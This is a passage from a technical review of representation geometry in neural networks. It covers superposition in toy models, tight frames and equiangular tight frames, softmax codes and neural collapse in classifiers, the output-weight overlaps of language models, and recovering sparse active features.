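For three features in a plane, one option is an equilateral triangle, with a = 1/2 for every pair. The loss from each pair is then 1/8, for a total of 3/8. The other option is an opposite pair with the third vector perpendicular to both. The loss from the opposite pair is 1/3 and the other two pairs add nothing, so the total is slightly lower. Elhage and colleagues expected the triangle to be optimal for three equal features, but by this calculation the arrangement with the opposite pair has a lower loss when features are rare enough.

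This result depends on the ReLU, which prevents negative outputs and so keeps the error on a feature from exceeding the feature's strength, s. Without the ReLU, the error would be a·t instead of the smaller of s and a·t, and the triangle would have the lower loss, 1/2 against 2/3. The ReLU reduces the error most when the overlap is large, so it is better to concentrate the interference on one pair than to spread it evenly. The same holds in more dimensions, where a regular simplex of d + 1 features has a loss of 1/3 + (d−1)/(6d²), while one opposite pair and d − 1 perpendicular vectors have a loss of 1/3.

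The simplest case, with two features and one dimension, shows how abruptly the best arrangement can change. If the model ignores one of two equally important features and always outputs that feature's average, the loss is the variance, p/3 − p²/4. If it places the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the loss is p²/3. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Below that density the opposite pair is better, and the best arrangement switches directly from one to the other without passing through intermediate ones. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features, trained ten models for each setting, and found sharp boundaries much like those they had calculated.

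Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features exactly, without biases, in a comment published with the paper. He found a further arrangement for dense and important features, in which both weights are about 1/√2, so the model reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. For equally important features, the loss of this arrangement is again p/3 − p²/4.

### More than two features per dimension

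Once n exceeds 2d, some features must overlap positively or be ignored. With five features in a plane, for example, the model can arrange four in a cross, reproduce each of those perfectly, and ignore the fifth. The average loss is then 1/15, or about 0.067, when exactly one of the five is active.

The alternative is a regular pentagon, in which each vector overlaps by 0.309 with its two neighbours and by −0.809 with the other two. With unit vectors and no biases, the loss is 0.064, only slightly better than that of the cross. Adding a negative bias helps more. If every vector has squared length 1.447 and every bias is −0.447, a feature at full strength gives an output of exactly 1 and its neighbours' outputs are zero. Features weaker than 0.309 also give an output of zero, but the average loss falls to 0.032, about half that of the cross. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of adjustment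 in trained models, which had slightly negative biases and longer vectors to compensate.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also trained models on this case with p = 0.05 and obtained a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent moved the others away from it. Making it rarer moved them closer, until at some point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model no longer represented the rare feature. Ignoring a feature adds less to the loss the rarer the feature is, so a jump like this is expected.

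### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

For their main geometric experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and varied the sparsity. Represented features have length close to one and ignored features have length close to zero, so ‖W‖² is roughly the number of features a model represents, and d/‖W‖² is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature.

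As the features became sparser, this ratio fell, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. It stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, and there the features formed opposite pairs, one pair per dimension. The calculations above make this plausible, since opposite pairs are the only way to represent 2d features in d dimensions without positive overlap.

To see what individual features do, Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of feature i as

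Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1, a member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and an ignored feature has 0.

In a tight frame of n unit vectors, the denominator is n/d, so every feature has dimensionality d/n. In the 400-feature experiment, the values clustered at a few such fractions, each of which belongs to a particular figure:

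| Figure | Vectors | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Largest absolute overlap | Welch bound | Tight | Equiangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | yes |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.809 | 0.612 | yes | no |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.805 (when tight) | 0.488 | at one height | no |

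The pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron are simplex ETFs in one, two and three dimensions respectively. The pentagon covers all directions of the plane equally, but the overlaps between its vectors have two different sizes, so it is not an ETF.

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees relative to the other. If its corners lie on the unit sphere at heights h and −h, the frame operator has eigenvalue 8h² along the vertical axis and 4(1 − h²) in the horizontal plane. The frame is tight only when these are equal, at h² = 1/3. Ivanov and colleagues list the antiprism among the tight frames without stating this condition. Without biases, L₁ is lowest at h² ≈ 0.308, where the dimensionality is 0.374. A tight antiprism has dimensionality 0.375, so the clustering near 3/8 can't show whether the trained figures were exactly tight.

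The cube also has eight corners in three dimensions, is tight, and gives each feature 3/8 of a dimension. But each corner has an overlap of 1/3 with three others. Turning one of its square faces relative to the opposite one to form the antiprism lowers the sum of squared positive overlaps at each corner from 0.333 to 0.260, which explains why training produces the antiprism.

Dimensionality alone cannot identify a figure or show whether it meets the Welch bound. The octahedron and the six diagonals of the icosahedron both have a dimensionality of 1/2, but only the diagonals form an ETF.

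### Figures in perpendicular subspaces

Each shape in the table spans at most three dimensions, while the model has 30. The model fits many shapes in by placing them in mutually orthogonal subspaces, which Elhage and colleagues call a tegum product. For example, the triangle and perpendicular opposite pair described earlier form a triangular bipyramid. If its five features shared the space equally, each would have dimensionality 3/5. In the experiment, the triangle's features instead had dimensionality 2/3 and the pair's had 1/2, the same as in a separate triangle and pair.

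Elhage and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps because it limits how many features can interfere with any one feature at the same time. The loss for two active features supports this suggestion, since it is lower when the overlap is concentrated on a few pairs. But it is also lower for opposite pairs than for triangles and tetrahedra, so it doesn't explain why these larger simplices appear. The lengths and biases that training adjusts may make them better than opposite pairs, or training may stop at a good arrangement that isn't the best.

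An orthogonal sum of simplices is generally not an ETF of the whole space, even when each simplex is an ETF of its own subspace. The table shows what happens when copies of a single figure fill 30 dimensions:

| Contents of the 30 dimensions | Vectors | Largest absolute overlap | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 opposite pairs | 60 | 1 | 0.130 |
| 15 triangles | 45 | 1/2 | 0.107 |
| 10 tetrahedra | 40 | 1/3 | 0.092 |

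Each of these sets is tight, because every subspace has the same ratio of vectors to dimensions. None is equiangular, because vectors from different figures are orthogonal. If figures with different ratios occur together, the set isn't tight either. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who prove when this readout identifies the active features, write that the learned W resembles an ETF "in certain cases". In a set of several figures, the resemblance holds only within each figure.

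### Correlated features

The results so far are for features that are active independently. Elhage and colleagues also trained small models on features that always occur together, as fur, ears and eyes might in photographs of animals, and on features that never occur together.

The models tended to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions. If there was no room for that, they placed the features close together, with positive overlap. This makes sense because features in opposite directions cancel when both are active, and these features are always active together. With even less room, the models merged them into a single direction. For six features in three correlated pairs, sparse inputs produced a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, while with denser inputs the model represented only the sum of each pair.

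Mutually exclusive features tended to share dimensions and to have negative overlap. If only one feature in a group can be active at a time, the group has no errors from two features being active together, and interference between its members adds no loss as long as their overlaps are not positive.

In larger models, features within a correlated group were nearly perpendicular to one another, even though the full set of features was in superposition. The geometry therefore depends on which features occur together as well as how many there are.

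### Why the groups are tight

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities of all features added up to about d when the features were packed efficiently, as if the features shared a fixed total. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea at Redwood Research in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They call the fraction of a dimension that a feature uses its *capacity*, and treat superposition as the problem of allocating a limited total capacity optimally among features. In their slightly different toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, less important ones a fraction of a dimension, and the least important none. They also found that the amount of sharing depends strongly on the activation function.

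The limit on the total follows from the eigenvalues of the frame operator F = WWᵀ. Let q_e be the fraction of feature i's squared length that lies in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ_e. The denominator of Dᵢ is then the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by these fractions:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ_e q_e λ_e.

Now compare this with the *leverage score* of the feature,

ℓᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² · Σ_e q_e/λ_e.

The function 1/λ is strictly convex for positive λ, so by Jensen's inequality the average of 1/λ is at least 1 divided by the average of λ. Hence Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, with equality only if the feature lies in one eigenspace.

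The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most d. In each eigenspace, the squared lengths of all the features' components add up to λ_e times the eigenspace's number of dimensions, and dividing by λ_e leaves the number of dimensions. Summing over the eigenspaces gives the rank. The dimensionalities therefore cannot add up to more than d. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out the connection to leverage scores in a comment published with the 2022 paper.

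Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the dimensionalities add up to d, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups that don't interfere with each other. On the subspace that each group spans, F is a multiple of the identity, so the group is a tight frame for that subspace.

Two earlier examples show both cases. In the first, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, and heads and tails form a pair perpendicular to it. The dimensionality is 2/3 for each vector in the triangle and 1/2 for each vector in the pair. These add up to 3, the full number of dimensions, and each group is tight. In the second, the plane vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2 have dimensionalities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 11/6 instead of 2. Some capacity is wasted because the first two vectors each have components in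 both eigenspaces.

The theorem assumes that the capacity is fully used, and the evidence for this comes from experiments. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models on 1,024 equally important features. They trained two models for each combination of 32 numbers of dimensions, between 16 and 512, and 50 levels of sparsity, from features always active to features active 1% of the time. The sum of the dimensionalities was close to d throughout.

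The sum fell slightly short of the rank of W when the features were very sparse, and some features then spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues prove a limit on such exceptions. If the sum is 1% below the rank of W, for example, features whose dimensionality is at least 10% below their leverage score can account for at most a tenth of the total leverage. They also show that when all features are equally sparse, tight frames with enough symmetry are fixed points of the eigenspaces under gradient flow, so gradient flow does not move features between groups once they form such frames. They do not prove that training must reach such a state.

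Full use of capacity explains why the features form tight frames, but not why they form particular shapes. Thirty opposite pairs in 30 dimensions all belong to the same eigenvalue, 2, so under the theorem they form one group of 60 vectors. Any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions would also satisfy the theorem, whether its overlaps were concentrated on a few pairs or spread over all of them. The simplex is an exception, because a tight frame of m + 1 unit vectors in m dimensions has a Naimark complement with a single row. Its overlaps therefore all have size 1/m, and it must be a regular simplex, possibly with some vectors reversed. The ReLU then favours the version in which every overlap is negative.

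### Doubts about real networks

Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research independently reproduced the plot of dimensions per feature, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI obtained plots similar to those of the individual dimensionalities. In follow-up work, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original researchers, found that the figures often become cleaner when there are more features for the same number of dimensions and when training lasts longer.

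Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less certain that the geometry and the jumps during training would carry over. They wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

The cleanest results are limited to features that are independent, equally important and equally sparse. Features in superposition in real networks almost certainly meet none of these conditions, and Elhage and colleagues had no general theory for that case. The pentagon experiment gave them some hope, because moderate differences between features only deformed the regular pentagon before a larger difference made it jump to another arrangement.

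The toy model also has only one task, reproducing its input, and uses the same matrix W to encode and decode. Ivanov and colleagues attribute their clean results mainly to this, because the gradient then depends on W only through the Gram matrix. They checked only in toy models that capacity is fully used.

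## Classifiers with more classes than dimensions

Like the toy models, a classifier with more than d + 1 classes has too few dimensions. A regular simplex with that many vertices does not fit into d dimensions, so the classifier cannot reach the lower limit on the cross-entropy that only a simplex attains. To find what replaces the simplex, Jiang and colleagues keep the unconstrained features model, in which the activations are free variables, and fix the length of every output weight vector and every activation at one. They also divide the scores by a *temperature* τ, the reciprocal of the scale s used earlier, so the score for class j is ⟨w_j, h⟩/τ. Systems with very many classes, such as face recognition, often normalise their vectors in this way and use a temperature well below 1.

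### The margin against the rest

As before, the loss on an example of class c depends only on the gaps ⟨w_c − w_j, h⟩ to the wrong classes j, now divided by τ. As the temperature falls, the smallest gap comes to dominate the loss. Let g be the smallest gap over all N training examples and all wrong classes. The average loss then satisfies

(1/N) log(1 + exp(−g/τ)) ≤ average loss ≤ log(1 + (n−1)exp(−g/τ)).

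If g is positive, both limits shrink like exp(−g/τ), so at a low enough temperature the arrangement with the larger g has the lower loss. Jiang and colleagues call maximising g the *hardmax problem* and its solutions *hardmax codes*. They prove that the arrangements that minimise cross-entropy approach hardmax codes as τ goes to zero.

For fixed output weights and unit-length activations, the largest possible value of the smallest gap of class c is the distance from w_c to the *convex hull* of the other output weights. The convex hull of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1. Let v be the point in this hull nearest to w_c. Because v is an average of the other output weights, the smallest gap for any unit vector h is at most ⟨w_c − v, h⟩, which is at most the distance ‖w_c − v‖. An activation that points from v towards w_c reaches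 this limit.

This distance is the *one-against-the-rest margin* of class c. A *softmax code* is a set of n unit vectors whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The output weights of a hardmax code always form a softmax code.

In a regular simplex, the nearest point of the hull is the average of the other corners, −w_c/(n−1), so the margin is n/(n−1). Jiang and colleagues prove that the simplex is the softmax code whenever n is at most d + 1, and that in the plane the softmax code is the regular polygon with n corners. The polygon's margin is 1 − cos(360°/n), which is 1 for four classes, 0.69 for five and 0.002 for a hundred. Two dimensions can separate any number of classes, because no point on a circle lies in the convex hull of other points on it, but the margin shrinks towards zero as classes are added.

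More dimensions allow much larger margins. If the activations equal the output weights, each gap is 1 minus an overlap, so the smallest margin for any set of vectors is at least 1 minus their largest signed overlap. The earlier random-sign calculation showed that 10,000 vectors in 512 dimensions can have all their overlaps below 0.27, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.73. The upper limit for this many classes is 1. According to Jiang and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed for a given margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. When they varied the last-layer dimension of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, test accuracy closely tracked the best possible margin.

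The Tammes problem is to spread points over a sphere so that the largest signed overlap between any two is as small as possible. It uses each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour, whereas the softmax code uses the distance to the convex hull of all the others. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that both problems have the same solutions, and they prove it for polygons and simplices.

The conjecture matters for whether activations equal output weights. A *rattler* complicates this because it is a vector that has room to move, with a margin larger than the smallest one. The hardmax problem doesn't fix the activations of such a class, so Jiang and colleagues prove that variation within classes vanishes only for classes that are not rattlers. If neither problem has rattlers, every hardmax code has activations equal to its output weights exactly when the two problems have the same solutions.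 Rattlers seem uncommon. Jiang and colleagues count 31 cases with rattlers among 182 known solutions of the Tammes problem, excluding the plane and sets of at most 2d vectors, which have none.

### What trained networks do

Jiang and colleagues tested these predictions on three kinds of image classifier, all with normalised activations and output weights. They narrowed the last layer to 10 dimensions for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. They used 512 dimensions for a dataset of faces from 10,000 people. During training, the variation within classes and the mismatch between class means and output weights both fell towards zero. The smallest margin rose towards the best value they could find by numerical optimisation.

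Temperature affected the margin as the theory predicts. On CIFAR100, the margin approached its optimum only at relatively low temperatures, which also gave the best test accuracy. On the face data, the final margin grew steadily as the temperature decreased.

The geometry also depends on fixing the vectors' lengths. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional last layer on 30 classes of CIFAR100. With normalised vectors, the class means spread evenly around the circle. With ordinary weight decay, the class means had different lengths and uneven spacing, and the output weights matched them only in direction. The same happened in the model with free activations, so a lack of network capacity can't explain it. The softmax code therefore describes normalised classifiers well, but is less reliable for others.

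In a regular simplex, all pairs of class vectors are equally far apart, but in most softmax codes some pairs are closer than others, so it matters which class gets which vector. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 in two dimensions on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The four output weights formed a square, and cats and dogs were neighbours in all five runs. The researchers then fixed the output weights before training. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, against 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. When they added deer and horses to make six classes, separating the similar pairs lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The cross-entropy of the free-activation model is the same for every assignment, since the model does not use the images. The preference for placing similar classes together must come from the data and the layers that the model leaves out.

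Because the class means and output weights match, one can set the output weights to a running average of the class means instead of training them. On CIFAR100 this gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. For a ResNet18 on a face dataset, it removes 31% of the trainable parameters.

### Between d + 2 and 2d classes

Apart from polygons and simplices, Jiang and colleagues found only examples of softmax codes. For n between d + 2 and 2d, they showed that the best possible margin is 1 and that any n corners of an orthoplex (the coordinate directions and their opposites) reach it. Alcala and colleagues have since shown that the softmax codes in this range are exactly the sets in which no two vectors have positive overlap, which are also the sets that reach Rankin's second bound.

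If no overlap is positive, then for each class c, all the other vectors lie in the half-space of points z with ⟨z, w_c⟩ ≤ 0. The distance from w_c to this half-space is 1, so the margin of every class is at least 1.

For the other direction, Alcala and colleagues use Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 or more points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point v. The earlier proof that d + 2 vectors cannot all overlap negatively produced such a point, once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

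- Suppose v is not zero. Since v is an average of the vectors in one group, ‖v‖² is an average of their inner products with v, so some wⱼ in the group has ⟨wⱼ, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖². Then ‖wⱼ − v‖² ≤ 1 − ‖v‖². But v also lies in the hull of the other group, so the margin of wⱼ is below 1.
- Suppose v is zero. Every vector is at distance 1 from the origin, which lies in the hull of the group it doesn't belong to, so no margin exceeds 1. If wⱼ and wₖ overlap positively, the hull of all vectors except wⱼ contains the whole segment from the origin to wₖ. Part of that segment is closer to wⱼ than the origin is, so the margin of wⱼ is again below 1.

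A margin of 1 for every class therefore requires that no overlap is positive and that v is zero. The point of the hull nearest to w_c is then the origin, at distance 1, and the best activation points from the origin towards w_c. So in every hardmax code in this range, all activations of a class equal its output weight vector, and there are no rattlers.

All these sets have the same margin, but their cross-entropies can differ at temperatures above zero. For five classes in three dimensions at τ = 1, the cross-entropy is 0.791 for the triangle with a perpendicular pair and 0.826 for the octahedron with one corner missing.

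Alcala and colleagues compare all the softmax codes in this way, with activations equal to output weights. By the classification of Cox, King and colleagues, each code splits into perpendicular groups. The loss is lowest when every group is a regular simplex and together they span the whole space. A simplex in x dimensions has x + 1 corners, so there must be n − d of them. What remains is how to divide the d dimensions among the simplices. Each corner of a simplex in x dimensions has overlap −1/x with x other vectors and 0 with the remaining n − x − 1. The simplex therefore contributes

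f(x) = (x + 1) · log(n − x − 1 + exp(1/τ) + x·exp(−1/(τx)))

to the total, and the average loss is the sum of these terms divided by n, minus 1/τ.

Alcala and colleagues prove that f is concave at low temperatures and convex at high ones. When f is concave, moving a dimension from a smaller simplex to a larger one lowers the loss, so the best code has one large simplex and otherwise only opposite pairs. When f is convex, the best code makes the simplices as equal in size as possible. The temperatures at which this holds depend on n.

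### Six classes in four dimensions

The smallest case with a real choice has six classes in four dimensions and therefore two simplices. They can be two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. Their losses follow from the formula for f:

| | Two triangles | Tetrahedron and pair |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap between different vectors | 3 | 10/3 |
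| Wrong classes at a gap of exactly 1, summed over classes | 18 | 16 |
| Cross-entropy at τ = 1 | 0.9361 | 0.9373 |
| Cross-entropy at τ = 0.1 | 0.0001368 | 0.0001243 |

The triangles are slightly better at temperature 1 and about 10% worse at 0.1. The two losses cross near τ = 0.51.

At low temperature, only the wrong classes with the smallest gap matter, and these are the perpendicular ones. Each class in a triangle has three of them. In the other arrangement, each of the four classes in the tetrahedron has two and each class in the pair has four, so the total is lower. One large simplex reduces the number of perpendicular pairs because more pairs of vectors can have negative inner products.

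At high temperature, one can expand the cross-entropy loss in powers of 1/τ. The first term that depends on the arrangement is the average overlap, which is zero for both figures because their vectors sum to zero. The next is the average squared overlap, which is smallest for a tight frame. The two triangles form a tight frame and the tetrahedron and pair do not, so the triangles have the lower loss. The sum of squared overlaps also appears in the proof of the Welch bound.

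The triangles are also the only six unit vectors in four dimensions, up to rotation, that form a tight frame and sum to zero. Their Naimark complement has two rows, one of which can be constant. Since all its columns have the same length, the entries of the other row must all have the same size, with three positive and three negative. The overlaps must therefore be −1/2 within each group of three and 0 between the groups.

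Alcala and colleagues compared only softmax codes with matching activations, so another arrangement might have a lower loss than any of these codes at a given positive temperature. They also proved their results for free activations and did not train networks to test which arrangement appears.

Toy models of superposition also produce simplices in perpendicular subspaces, but the candidates rank differently under their loss. With unit vectors, no biases and two active features, the earlier calculation gives a loss of 0.75 for the two triangles and 0.70 for the tetrahedron and pair. Two opposite pairs and two vectors perpendicular to everything else have a lower loss, 0.67. For a classifier, this arrangement is a softmax code but never the best one, because the loss could fall if the two separate vectors joined a simplex.

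### Next-token prediction

Beyond 2d classes, some overlaps must be positive, and outside the plane there is no general description of softmax codes. Language models are far beyond this point, with tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. According to Alcala and colleagues, Lu and Steinerberger showed that for a fixed number of dimensions, the optimal vectors spread uniformly over the sphere as the number of classes goes to infinity. A uniform distribution has an average squared overlap of 1/d, but we can infer little from it about individual pairs. A vocabulary is also far too small to fill a high-dimensional sphere. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, where there are 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations of signs for the coordinates.

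Real text also violates the other assumptions behind the theory. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that some tokens are far more frequent than others, models usually see their training data only a few times, and the same context can have several continuations. For example, more than half of the texts in their dataset begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma.

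Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had 64 to 1,024 dimensions and 1 to 12 layers. Wu and Papyan treated each of the 29,233 tokens as a class, so the mean of a class is the average last-layer activation over all contexts that precede that token.

Some parts of neural collapse became stronger as the models grew. The variation within classes fell relative to the distance between them, mostly as width increased, and predictions from the output weights more often matched the class with the nearest mean. The class means also became more evenly spread, as measured by the logarithms of the distances between them, but did not align better with the output weights.

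The average cosine between centred class means fell to about 0.001, while the standard deviation of the cosines divided by their average rose. Wu and Papyan take this as a sign that interference concentrates on some pairs, but the ratio can also rise simply because the average approaches zero. An average of 0.001 also doesn't mean that typical pairs are that close to perpendicular. By the Welch calculation, the root-mean-square cosine of 29,233 vectors in 1,024 dimensions is at least about 0.031, so positive and negative cosines must largely cancel in the average.

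Better models had more evenly spread class means, but larger models are better for many reasons. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data. Even spread accounted for 49% of the variance in validation loss, and equal angles for 22%. These are correlations in one small architecture after a single pass through the data, so they don't show that spreading the means evenly makes a model better.

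Complete collapse would conflict with the training objective. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the continuations. Two contexts followed by the same token often differ in which other tokens could have followed, so they need different probabilities and therefore different activations. If all contexts before a comma had the same activation, the model would have to make the same prediction for all of them.

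Semantic similarity also works against equal spacing, as it did for cats and dogs. Later work addresses both issues. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) is about "information floors" in language models, while *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) and *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) are about the semantic geometry that next-token prediction produces.

### Overlaps in language models' output weights

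The output weights of published language models are easier to study than their class means, because measuring them requires no training data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the output weights of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the last matrix of each model, which has one row of weights per token, rescaled each row to length one and computed the overlap between every pair of rows.

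The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/d. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They did not report the largest overlap for these models, so their results don't show how close the coherence comes to the Welch bound.

The average overlap cannot settle the question either, because random directions already have almost the lowest possible average. We would expect a measured value near 1/d from an ETF, if one existed, but also from vectors with no particular arrangement. Such a value shows only that the rows do not strongly favour some directions.

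Liu and colleagues compared overlaps with the Welch bound in more detail in toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, except that some features were more frequent than others. To obtain strong superposition, in which every feature has a vector of substantial length, they replaced weight decay with a term that pushes all lengths towards one. The more frequent features, about d²/2 of them, then had vectors slightly longer than one. This number is close to Gerzon's limit for equiangular lines, and the mean squared overlap of these vectors was close to the square of the Welch bound.

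This match has the same weakness, since random vectors would show it too. The spread of the overlap sizes, which is zero in an ETF, is more informative. When the features had similar frequencies, the overlap sizes of their vectors varied less than for random vectors, although they did not form an exact ETF. When the frequencies were very unequal, the sizes could vary more than for random vectors.

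These measurements were meant to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. In the toy models with strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d for several quite different distributions of feature frequency. With weak superposition, the model ignores most features, and the loss depends on how often the ignored ones occur.

Liu and colleagues extend the explanation to language models by treating each token as a feature. Suppose the last-layer activation points exactly along the output weights of the correct token. Every other token's score then contains its overlap with the correct one. If the overlaps are small, one can expand the cross-entropy in powers of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the first-order terms depend on the language, not the model's size, so the leading dependence on size comes from the squared overlaps. These average about 1/d, so this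 part of the loss should be proportional to 1/d.

To test this, they measured the losses of the four model families on four text collections and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^α + constant,

with the same C and α throughout and a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, near the predicted value of 1. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

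The agreement is suggestive, but the wider models are also deeper, and the number of parameters grows roughly as d^2.5, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of overall size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other layers must also contribute to the loss, and assume that this contribution falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output weights but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when one varies the width or the feature statistics.

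Even if the explanation is right, it requires only an average squared overlap of about 1/d, so random directions would give the same scaling as an ETF.

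## Recovering active features from an equiangular tight frame

The difference between an ETF and random directions shows when several features are active together. Interference from the active features then adds up on every other feature, and the worst total depends on the largest overlaps and their signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many active features a set of directions can tolerate. In their model, each feature is either on or off, so x is a vector of ones and zeros. They use the toy models' readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and count it as successful if its output is nonzero exactly where x is. This criterion requires the readout to identify the active features, but not to have a small mean squared error.

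### A test for the worst case

Suppose the vectors have length one and at most k features are active. Before the bias, the reading of feature i is the sum of its overlaps with the other active features, plus 1 if feature i is active.

- If feature i is inactive, its reading is at most Pₖ, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps.
- If feature i is active, at most k − 1 others are, and its reading is at least 1 − Nₖ₋₁, where Nₖ₋₁ is the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps.

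The output is nonzero when the reading exceeds the threshold −bᵢ. A threshold that works for every such input exists exactly when the highest inactive reading is below the lowest active one:

Pₖ + Nₖ₋₁ < 1.

The set tolerates k active features if this holds for every feature i, and bᵢ = −Pₖ is then a suitable bias. Checking the condition only requires sorting each row of the Gram matrix. The corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the null space property, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

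The condition assumes that each feature is either 0 or 1. If an active feature could have any strength between α and 1, its lowest reading would be α − Nₖ₋₁, and the right side of the condition would be α instead of 1.

In a regular simplex, every overlap is −1/d, so Pₖ is zero, Nₖ₋₁ is (k−1)/d, and the condition holds for every k up to d. Any d of the d + 1 features can therefore be active and still be recovered without a bias. When d are active, the readout is 1/d for each active feature and −1 for the inactive one. Recovery fails only when all d + 1 features are active, because their vectors sum to zero.

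### The limit for larger ETFs

To see how much the signs of the overlaps matter, let k′ be the largest k for which every feature's k − 1 largest absolute overlaps sum to less than 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the true limit lies between ⌊k′/2⌋ and k′. For sets without positive overlaps, such as the simplex, the limit is k′.

In an ETF with coherence c, the k − 1 largest absolute overlaps add up to (k−1)c, so k′ is 1/c rounded up to a whole number. Every real ETF with more than d + 1 vectors is at the lower end of the range. Its exact limit is

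k = k′/2, rounded down, where k′ = √(d(n−1)/(n−d)), rounded up.

For n much larger than d, this is about √d/2. The guarantees for some of the real ETFs met so far, together with a simplex and a frame of 50 vectors, are:

| Vectors | Dimensions | Size of every overlap | Active features tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (simplex) | 25 | 1/25 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 1/7 | 3 |
| 276 | 23 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 36 | 15 | 1/5 | 2 |
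| 28 | 7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/√5 | 1 |

The 28 vectors in seven dimensions reach both the Welch bound and Gerzon's limit, but this readout can fail when only two features are active.

The factor of two comes from having overlaps of both signs. If a feature has at least k positive and k − 1 negative overlaps, the condition for it is (2k−1)c < 1, whereas with only negative overlaps it would be (k−1)c < 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that all features of a larger real ETF, with at most one exception, have a substantial number of overlaps of each sign. Their proof uses the link between ETFs and strongly regular graphs, but the reason can also be seen in the Gram matrix G = WᵀW.

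Tightness implies G² = (n/d)G. Write the overlap of vectors i and j as c·sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is 1 or −1, and compare the entries of the two sides in row i and column j:

2c·sᵢⱼ + c² Σ sᵢₗsⱼₗ = (n/d)c·sᵢⱼ, so Σ sᵢₗsⱼₗ = sᵢⱼ(n/d − 2)/c.

The sums run over the n − 2 other vectors l. When n = 2d, the right side is zero, so the overlaps of vectors i and j with these other vectors have the same sign for exactly half of them and opposite signs for the rest. Two features therefore cannot both have almost only positive overlaps, because their signs would then agree almost everywhere. The same argument rules out two features with almost only negative overlaps, or one with almost only positive overlaps and the other with almost only negative ones.

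For other values of n, the agreement need not be exactly half, but it is close enough for the same conclusion. With at most one exception, every feature has at least

n/4 − 1 − |n/d − 2|/(4c)

overlaps of each sign. An exception can occur because reversing vectors can make all the overlaps of one chosen feature negative. In the frame of 50 vectors, that feature alone would tolerate seven active features instead of three. The guarantee has to cover every feature, though, so the reversal doesn't improve it.

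### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with an ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, where every overlap between two different vectors is 1/7 or −1/7. The vectors sum to zero, so each row of the Gram matrix does too, which means every feature has 28 negative overlaps and 21 positive ones.

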